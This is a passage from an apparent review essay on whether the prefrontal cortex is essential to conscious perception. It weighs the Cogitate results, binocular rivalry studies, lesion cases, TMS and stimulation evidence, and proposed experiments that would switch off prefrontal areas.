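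Overall, people chose "the sound" only 19% of the time, and only 33% even at the clearest level. Yet at some noise levels, people identified about 95% of the vowels when that was their task, but when it was not, they mostly said that something else was on their minds. Block suggests that they may still have heard the vowels in the background on those trials, without the widespread activity. This is possible, but the experiment did not test whether they had. The experiment makes the bored monkey problem more credible, but it does not show that thought explains Kapoor's result.

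Block also objects to evidence from earlier PFC activity. In 2022 Bellet and colleagues showed ten pictures a second, each masking the one before, and decoded them from the PFC 60 milliseconds after they appeared. Block replies that activity this early belongs to the first forward sweep, which he, like Lamme, considers unconscious. If any later signal about content might be automatic thought, it is hard to see how recordings alone could satisfy him. He concedes that some theorists could count automatic cognition as part of the experience, but he thinks they need to defend that view.

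### Switches that people did not notice

Block wanted experiments that keep people from having thoughts in response to what they see, and he believed that Brascamp and colleagues had run one in 2015. They showed each eye a different pattern of moving dots, and the dots changed direction at random every 300 milliseconds. When the two eyes saw dots of different colors, people noticed their perception switching from one eye's pattern to the other's. When the colors were the same, a switch looked like one of the regular changes in direction, and people could not detect it better than chance. fMRI showed prefrontal activity linked to the switches when the colors differed, but none when they were the same.

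The experimenters checked that rivalry still occurred with dots of the same color. In one test, they showed the two eyes patterns of different density, and people tended to report the density of one pattern rather than a mixture.

Michel and Morales cite this experiment as evidence for the PFC's role in consciousness, but Block draws the opposite conclusion. He holds that people's experience changed at each switch, because the dots they saw were now moving differently, and that they failed to notice. If so, conscious perception changed without any change in the PFC.

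In a 2020 letter, Ian Phillips and Morales objected that stimuli people can't tell apart look the same, and that the rivalry might have been unconscious. Block quotes the letter in *Finessing the Bored Monkey Problem* (2020) and replies that the patterns differed in the direction of every dot, so they could look different without the difference being noticeable. This reply doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether an experience can change without the person being able to tell.

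Phillips and Morales had a better objection, which does not depend on that question. People saw the dots change every 300 milliseconds, whether or not their perception switched between the eyes. If the PFC followed all these changes, a switch would be one more change and might add no detectable activity. Block answered that rivalry weakens one group of neurons and strengthens another, so switches should look different from ordinary changes if those neurons are in the PFC. But Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues point out that these groups could compete in sensory areas, with PFC activity reflecting only the outcome.

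Block had accepted that fMRI might be too coarse to detect a prefrontal difference between two such similar patterns, so the experiment gives little support to either side.

### How much the prefrontal cortex would have to copy

Benjamin Kozuch, a philosopher at the University of Alabama, raised a different objection in the symposium on The Brains Blog. At any moment, people seem to experience many colors, shapes, sounds and other sensory details. If the PFC has to represent them all, it must duplicate a huge amount of information that sensory areas already hold. Kozuch could see no evolutionary reason for an area devoted to planning and control to do this. Michel and Morales had pointed out that researchers can decode some sensory content from the PFC, but he replied that "some" is far less than the theory needs. One would also expect to find a little sensory content there if the PFC merely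 monitors perception.

Michel agreed that this would be a problem for re-representational theories if experience is rich, but their defenders can deny that it is rich. The brain might summarize a crowd of objects instead of representing each one, or fill in parts of the scene that it has not represented in detail. He also thought that evolutionary arguments about consciousness were too speculative to carry much weight.

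Kozuch answered that people still experience something in the parts of a scene that the brain fills in. Studies in which people mistake visual noise for a pattern at the edge of vision show that they can be wrong about what is there, not that they experience nothing. The PFC would then have to represent different content, but not necessarily less of it. This is a good reply to the appeal to filling in, but it doesn't address summaries, which could reduce the amount the PFC has to copy. Kozuch and Michel eventually largely agreed that re-representational theories are less plausible if experience is rich. Relational theories avoid the objection because they don't require a copy.

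### The Cogitate experiments

The Cogitate Consortium tested how much of an experience can be decoded from the PFC. Supporters of global workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed with neutral researchers on predictions and on what would count as failure. The neutral researchers then collected and analyzed the data. The results appeared in *Nature* as Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

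Of the 256 participants, 120 did the task in an fMRI scanner, 102 did it while researchers recorded their brains' magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each category had 20 examples, shown facing left, right or forward. In each block of trials, people watched for two particular images, such as one face and one object. The other two categories were irrelevant in that block, and the direction an image faced never mattered.

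For global workspace theory to pass the first test, both the category and the orientation of images had to be decodable from the PFC. Category was decodable. Using data from prefrontal electrodes, classifiers trained on irrelevant images and tested on relevant ones distinguished faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With data from electrodes at the back of the brain, accuracy was over 95%.

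However, the researchers could not reliably tell the direction of a face from prefrontal electrodes or fMRI of the PFC, while posterior electrodes gave about 95% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The magnetic recordings reached only 35%, possibly because signal leaked from the back of the brain. They also found no prefrontal information about which particular face, object or symbol a person was looking at.

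The second test concerned timing. Global workspace theorists had predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after an image appeared and another after it disappeared, when people became conscious of the blank screen. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of bursts. A looser analysis found one electrode that responded at both moments, though earlier than predicted. The same method detected the predicted pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the missing prefrontal response, like the missing P3b, is hard to attribute to an insensitive method.

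Integrated information theory also did badly. Its supporters had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronized for as long as an image was in view, but Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchronization, mostly at lower frequencies than the theory required. This failure is less certain than the missing prefrontal response because they had only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas. Some posterior activity did last as long as the image, as the theory predicted, but information about orientation faded after half a second.

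The results about content fit the argument from report well. The PFC carried information about category, which was relevant to the task in half the blocks, but little or none about orientation, which was never relevant. Ferrante and colleagues tried to exclude effects of the task by decoding across relevant and irrelevant images, but they acknowledge that people may still have paid some attention to the irrelevant categories. The experiment also had no unseen images, so decoding a category from the PFC does not show that the information was conscious.

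The electrodes may partly explain the failure to decode orientation. Kapoor and colleagues found sites in the monkey PFC that preferred opposite directions of motion and were only about 0.4 millimeters apart. Standard electrodes in human patients average activity over several millimeters of cortex, so they could easily miss a code this fine. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record from single neurons.

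If the PFC really doesn't represent orientation and identity, that counts against re-representational versions of both global workspace and higher-order theory. Block argues that it doesn't count against relational theories in which the PFC holds only pointers, signals that indicate where in the sensory areas the content is stored. Prefrontal theorists could also propose that the PFC copies a general category, such as "face", and holds pointers to the details.

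Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the end of an image, but the burst did not appear. Pointers do not explain its absence, because the prediction did not require the burst to carry any content. Higher-order theorists had made no such prediction, so this result is mainly a problem for global workspace theory.

### Faint faces and a null result in the frontal lobe

The Cogitate experiments could not compare seeing with not seeing. Stockart, Msheik and colleagues (2025), in *Cortical evidence accumulation for visual perception occurs irrespective of reports*, made that comparison in 29 patients with electrodes deep in the brain. The patients looked at faces so faint that they missed some of them. In the first experiment they pressed a button as soon as they saw a face, and in the second they answered after a delay. In the third they gave no report, and the experimenters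 showed faces at two strengths, assuming people would see the stronger ones more often.

The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish seen from unseen faces in the first experiment. According to their later review, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, the classifiers worked in every region examined when people answered after a delay. When people gave no reports, the classifiers could tell stronger faces from weaker ones in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not in the parietal or frontal cortex.

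This result is harder for relational theorists to explain than the failure to decode orientation. If the PFC works like the light switch in Michel's comparison, its activity should at least show whether someone is seeing a face. But the test had two limitations. The stronger faces were physically different, so the visual cortex may have responded to their strength whether or not people saw them. The classifiers had also learned from trials with reports, so they could have missed a prefrontal signal for seeing if reporting dominated what they learned. Michael Pereira, one of the researchers, told Université Grenoble Alpes that the role of the PFC still needed to be clarified.

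Other experiments without reports have found frontal activity. Kronemer and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, used eye measurements to infer whether people had seen a faint face. fMRI showed more activity in frontal and parietal networks for attention and executive control when people saw the face, even without a report. Because these networks direct attention, the activity may reflect attending to the face rather than seeing it.

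The 2026 version of *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* concludes that recordings from inside the human brain are broadly consistent with an NCC in sensory areas beyond the first stage of processing. It also notes that, without reports, direct recordings from animals show clear prefrontal activity, while fMRI and scalp recordings often do not. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the two Cogitate theories in monkeys and mice.

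## Lesions, stimulation and proposed tests of causation

Recordings can show what the PFC does while someone sees something, but not whether the person would still see it if the PFC stopped working. To find that out, researchers study people and animals after an injury, an operation or an experiment has disrupted the PFC. "Minority Reports" left the discussion of lesions to Odegaard, Knight and Lau, but Michel answered the lesion argument in a 2022 review he wrote without Morales.

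### The lesion argument

Kozuch (2013), in *Prefrontal lesion evidence against higher-order theories of consciousness*, made the argument precise. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the subject represents it. If so, some part of the brain must produce these representations, and conscious vision must depend on it. Kozuch calls such a part an integral area. He argues that at least one integral area lies in the PFC, because the PFC monitors and supervises activity elsewhere in the brain. Damage to an integral area should leave striking gaps in what a person sees. Since damage to the PFC never seems to do this, he concludes that higher-order theories are probably false. Boly and colleagues rely on many of the same patients.

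Some of the best evidence comes from a 1949 study by Heath and colleagues. Surgeons removed parts of the PFC on both sides of the brain in 23 psychiatric patients, and researchers tested their vision before and after. They measured sharpness with letter charts and checked for blind spots by showing small white objects against a black screen in a candle-lit room. They found no loss of sharpness, color vision or visual field, and no patient said that things looked different. In three of the patients, the surgeons had removed the dorsolateral PFC, which higher-order theorists often consider the area most likely to be integral to consciousness.

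Patient A, a more famous case, lost much of both frontal lobes to surgery. He later toured a neurological institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists, and nobody noticed anything unusual about him for more than an hour.

Odegaard, Knight and Lau replied that surgeons had removed less than later writers assumed. Pictures of Patient A's brain show large parts of the right PFC still in place. Boly and colleagues describe another patient, KM, as having lost nearly all of the PFC on both sides, but according to the original report, the loss was about a third of the frontal lobes. Odegaard and colleagues also argued that the PFC has a good deal of redundancy. Its processing is distributed across many neurons, and after damage to one side, other frontal and parietal areas may compensate.

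Knight had tested patients with near-complete damage to the outer PFC on both sides, and many seemed unaware of the world around them. There are few detailed reports of such patients because they can rarely take part in formal tests. However, a person who doesn't respond may still be conscious. Kozuch makes this point about akinetic mutism, a condition in which people are awake but hardly speak or act, and which can follow severe damage to the anterior cingulate cortex. One patient who recovered said that she had followed conversations but had "nothing to say". Knight's cases are therefore hard to use as evidence for either side.

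Kozuch also doubts that redundancy can explain the missing deficits. A backup area would have to represent nearly everything that the damaged area had represented, and he sees no evolutionary reason for the brain to represent so much twice. Adults also don't often recover a lost function completely. Many of the patients had lasting problems with planning or memory, so the brain would have had to repair the mechanism for consciousness while neighboring mechanisms stayed impaired. Full recovery is therefore unlikely to explain every case, although this argument doesn't apply to patients whose surgeons left much of the PFC in place.

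The argument also depends on what a deficit would be like. In *Underwhelming force* (2021), Kozuch again assumes that every visible detail needs its own higher-order representation. Losing some of these would create patches that lack color, motion or any visual experience. Because prefrontal neurons take part in many representations and rarely form a map of the visual field, he expects the patches to be scattered and to shift from moment to moment, which people would surely notice.

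This prediction is plausible for theories on which the PFC represents each feature separately. It is less plausible if the PFC mainly tags activity in visual areas, as Morales and Lau suggest, because damage might then make the whole scene slightly less vivid. Kozuch (2023), in *A Legion of Lesions*, thinks this kind of fading would be just as remarkable. But a slight, uniform loss of vividness seems much easier to miss than a moving blind spot.

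### What a patient's report can show

To refute a prefrontal theory, a critic needs a patient who has an experience while the mechanism the theory requires is impaired. But the critic learns about the experience from the patient's report, and Michel argues that the report is evidence that the mechanism still works.

Suppose a woman with prefrontal damage says that she sees red. On global workspace theory, she experiences red when her representation of red becomes available to systems such as memory and speech. She could not report it unless it had reached the systems she uses to speak, so her report is evidence that the damage has spared enough of her workspace for her to experience red. On higher-order theory, she experiences red only if she is aware of herself as seeing red. If her report is sincere, she has this awareness, so her self-monitoring must still work too.

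Kozuch had already questioned part of this reasoning. Saying there is a Z on a chart is different from saying one sees a Z, and a person might do the first without representing her own mental state. This weakens the reply for higher-order theory, because many of the old tests only required people to report letters and objects, but not for global workspace theory, because a person needs access to the letter to make either statement.

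A bigger problem for Michel is that his reply defends the theories better than it defends the PFC's role in them. If someone with no PFC could describe what she saw, her report would show that access and self-monitoring can work without it. Global workspace theory might still be true, but its workspace would not need the PFC. In a related objection, Kozuch argued in 2023 that if the mechanism survived in every patient who could report normal vision, higher-order theorists have to explain why damage to the places where they expect to find it never disables it. Michel therefore also needs the anatomical reply, that the patients still had enough working PFC.

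The reply can also make prefrontal theories look untestable, because it treats any patient who reports an experience as having a working mechanism. Michel answers that only uncontrolled, spontaneous reports have this problem. He accepts that experiments can detect deficits, for instance by making a stimulus harder to see and comparing patients with healthy people. Experimenters can also measure how visible people find a stimulus separately from how accurately they identify it. If large and well-mapped prefrontal damage affected neither visibility ratings nor detection, that would count against the theories, and the evidence would not depend on patients remarking that the world looks normal.

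He also thinks survivorship bias helps explain why the literature contains so few patients who lost consciousness after prefrontal damage. An injury that destroyed the whole PFC would probably kill most people, and survivors who cannot perform any task make poor case studies. Researchers therefore mostly describe people with smaller injuries, often long after the damage occurred.

Patients may also not notice what they have lost. Some people who lose half of their visual field after a stroke are unaware of it. Three studies put the proportion at 19%, 62% and 88%. Michel suspects that timing explains much of the difference, because the study that found 19% tested patients a week after the stroke, while the one that found 62% tested them after a day. He expects unawareness to be common after prefrontal damage, since people probably need the PFC to detect their own deficits.

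But if unawareness fades within a week, it can't easily explain why patients fail to complain for years. Boly and colleagues describe a young man who fell on an iron spike that went through both frontal lobes. He later married, raised two children and had a professional life, and he never complained of perceptual problems. Kozuch adds that in routine examinations patients copy drawings and name colors, which should expose large gaps even in people who have not noticed them. Michel could reply that prefrontal damage makes unawareness permanent, but Kozuch thinks that people who could no longer introspect at all would be easy to identify.

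### Evidence that disruption changes perception

Del Cul and colleagues (2009) ran the kind of controlled experiment that Michel recommends. They flashed a target, then a mask of four letters, and varied the interval between the two. Patients with prefrontal damage needed an interval about 20 milliseconds longer than healthy people did to report seeing the target. The damage also affected visibility ratings more than accuracy, as higher-order theorists would expect.

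Kozuch objects that the patients had only slightly more difficulty seeing a stimulus that was already hard to see. Boly and colleagues take the result to mean that the PFC influences activity in the areas responsible for experience but isn't one of them. The experiment refutes the claim that prefrontal damage leaves perception unaffected, but such a small effect fits Boly and colleagues' interpretation as well as it fits Michel's.

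Rounis and colleagues (2010) temporarily disrupted the dorsolateral PFC in healthy volunteers using transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which sends magnetic pulses through the skull. The form they used can dampen activity for up to 20 minutes. On each trial, volunteers saw two masked shapes side by side, said which was on which side, and rated how clear they looked compared with other trials. After stimulation, they rated the shapes as less clear but identified them about as accurately as before. Their ratings also became worse predictors of whether their answers were right.

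This is close to the pattern that higher-order theorists predict, but the finding about metacognition is disputed. Bor and colleagues (2017) repeated the test with some changes and found no impairment. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) replied that the new study's rules for excluding participants made a real effect harder to detect. Even if the original result is sound, someone who rates a shape as less clear may still have seen it.

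Neglect is a more dramatic deficit in which people fail to notice things on one side, and may eat the food on only half of a plate. It usually follows parietal damage but can also follow damage to the frontal lobe. In a 1981 experiment, Crowne and colleagues damaged the frontal eye field on one side of monkeys' brains and then showed them two threatening objects at once, one on each side. The monkeys responded only to the object on the same side as the damage. Michel argues that activity in the visual cortex is not enough for consciousness, because the visual cortex of people with neglect can still process an unnoticed object extensively.

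The argument works only if neglect removes the experience, and not just attention to it. Kozuch favors the view that it removes only attention, because the frontal eye field belongs to a network that controls attention. He also points out that damage to both sides does not make people neglect everything, as it should if each side made half of the visual field conscious. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves open whether people can experience an object they completely fail to notice, a question on which Block and his critics also disagreed.

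Michel cites TMS experiments on bistable images, which people see alternately in two ways. Weilnhammer and colleagues (2021) found that stimulating the inferior frontal cortex made the switches less frequent. The PFC therefore influences the switches rather than only reacting to them. But Michel accepts that it might help select what people see without being part of the experience.

The same problem affects his evidence about feedback. Signals passing forward through the visual system rely largely on AMPA receptors, while feedback depends more on NMDA receptors. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors and can cause a loss of consciousness at high doses. Several studies have linked this loss to weaker communication between frontal and parietal areas. People with schizophrenia, which researchers associate with abnormal regulation of NMDA receptors, also need a longer gap between a stimulus and a mask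 to see the stimulus. Yet in an experiment by Dehaene and colleagues (2003), unseen numbers influenced responses to later numbers as much in people with schizophrenia as in other people.

This pattern supports a role for feedback, but ketamine and schizophrenia affect much more than the PFC. Lamme's theory also predicts that weaker feedback will impair conscious vision while sparing unconscious processing, if the feedback passes between visual areas.

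In a 2018 experiment that implicated the PFC more directly, Pal and colleagues woke anesthetized rats by activating the PFC with a drug that acts on the acetylcholine system. The same treatment in two parietal areas did not wake them. This is good evidence that the PFC can help restore wakefulness, but it does not show that the PFC makes an awake animal conscious of a particular sight.

### Electrical stimulation

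During some brain operations, surgeons pass a weak current through parts of an awake patient's cortex and ask what the patient notices. Stimulating early visual areas makes people see flashes of light, and stimulating face-selective areas can distort a face they are looking at. According to Boly and colleagues, stimulating most of the frontal cortex does not change the content of experience in this way, although it can interrupt tasks and cause involuntary movements.

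Raccah, Block and Fox reviewed the evidence from stimulation in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?* (2021). They found that stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobe, or the anterior cingulate cortex could alter experience. Stimulation seldom did so at the front and outer side of the PFC, where many higher-order theorists expect to find the mechanism for conscious vision.

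Naccache and colleagues published a response the same year, and Raccah and colleagues answered it. Michel adds that patients may not notice a deficit if surgeons only ask them for comments. In a 2005 experiment, researchers stimulated a pathway that ends in the lateral PFC while a patient tried to mark the middle of a line. The stimulation caused neglect, which the researchers would probably have missed if they had only asked the patient how things looked.

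This is a good reason to combine stimulation with tasks, but it explains only why losses of experience might be missed. On a re-representational theory, stimulation should sometimes also create or distort an experience, which a patient would be more likely to mention. Such reports may be lacking because a current activates many neurons tuned to different features at once and so fails to produce a coherent representation. Their absence is less of a problem for relational theories, which do not require the PFC to create any content.

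In *The role of Prefrontal cortex in conscious perception*, Rafael Malach, a neuroscientist at the Weizmann Institute of Science, proposes a simpler account of the lesion and stimulation evidence, in which each part of the cortex is responsible for its own kind of conscious content. For example, damage to a motion area can cause motion blindness, and stimulating it can make people see movement. Malach assigns the experiences of thinking, speaking, reporting and introspecting to the PFC, so on this view the PFC matters for those experiences but not for vision.

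Malach accepts that the PFC responds to visible stimuli even when people do not report them. But visual signals also reach the hippocampus and, when people watch actors handle objects in a film, an area that represents touch on the hands. He concludes that activity in an area does not show that conscious vision depends on it. This is a fair warning about recordings. His own case depends on lesions and stimulation, which he admits are imprecise and should be trusted only when many cases agree.

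### Switching the prefrontal cortex off

In 2022 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published opposing reviews by Michel and Malach, along with their joint proposal, *Making progress on the prefrontal debate*. In it they agreed on an experiment that could decide between their views. Researchers would first identify the relevant prefrontal areas by comparing conscious with unconscious perception. They would then briefly block activity in those areas on both sides of the brain while showing the participant vivid images. Once the areas were working again, they would ask the participant to recall freely what they had experienced.

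On Malach's view, the participant might be unable to introspect or report during the blockage but should remember the images afterward. He compares this to watching an absorbing film, when people think little about their own experience but can still describe it later. On Michel's view, the participant should say they experienced none of the images. They might still pick the right image from several options, because the brain could have stored it unconsciously, so the researchers would have to ask about the experience itself rather than rely on a recognition test.

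What researchers would target depends on which version of prefrontal theory they are testing. To test a re-representational theory, they would block areas from which they could decode the image. To test a relational theory, they could block areas that become more active during conscious perception, or try to stop only the feedback from those areas to the visual cortex. Re-representational theorists consider this feedback incidental.

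The results might be less decisive than Michel and Malach hope. Blocking the PFC could prevent people from forming memories that they can later recall, so a participant who remembered nothing might still have seen the images. A vivid memory of seeing them would be more damaging to prefrontal theories, provided the researchers had blocked the right areas completely.

Nobody can yet do this precisely in people. Doctors can anesthetize one frontal lobe before surgery, in the Wada test, but not with the timing or precision the experiment needs. Repeated TMS has similar limits. Experimenters can block chosen areas much more precisely in animals, but animals cannot describe what they remember experiencing.

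Michel and Malach also suggest the reverse experiment, in which researchers would block local feedback loops in the visual cortex but leave its long-range connections intact. Malach would expect conscious vision to disappear. A re-representational theorist would expect conscious vision to continue as long as the information still reached the PFC, while some relational theorists would agree with Malach. When they wrote, no method for doing this existed, even in animals.

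Focused ultrasound could make some tests in people more practical. In 2025 Daniel Freeman, Brian Odegaard, Seung-Schik Yoo and Michel published a paper proposing experiments that would use it to study conscious perception, but they did not report results from them. Ultrasound can pass through the skull and converge on an area a few millimeters across, even deep in the brain, where TMS cannot target areas precisely. This would let researchers disturb specific areas in healthy volunteers during controlled tasks. But if conscious content is spread across the PFC, as Michel thinks possible, disturbing such a small area might have no visible effect.

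As part of the planned Cogitate experiments in monkeys and mice, Gibbons and colleagues propose a related test. They would manipulate the PFC and measure how well they can still decode conscious content from the posterior parietal cortex. If decoding became worse, that would show that information in the parietal cortex depends on the PFC, but they would still have to show that the animal's experience had also changed.
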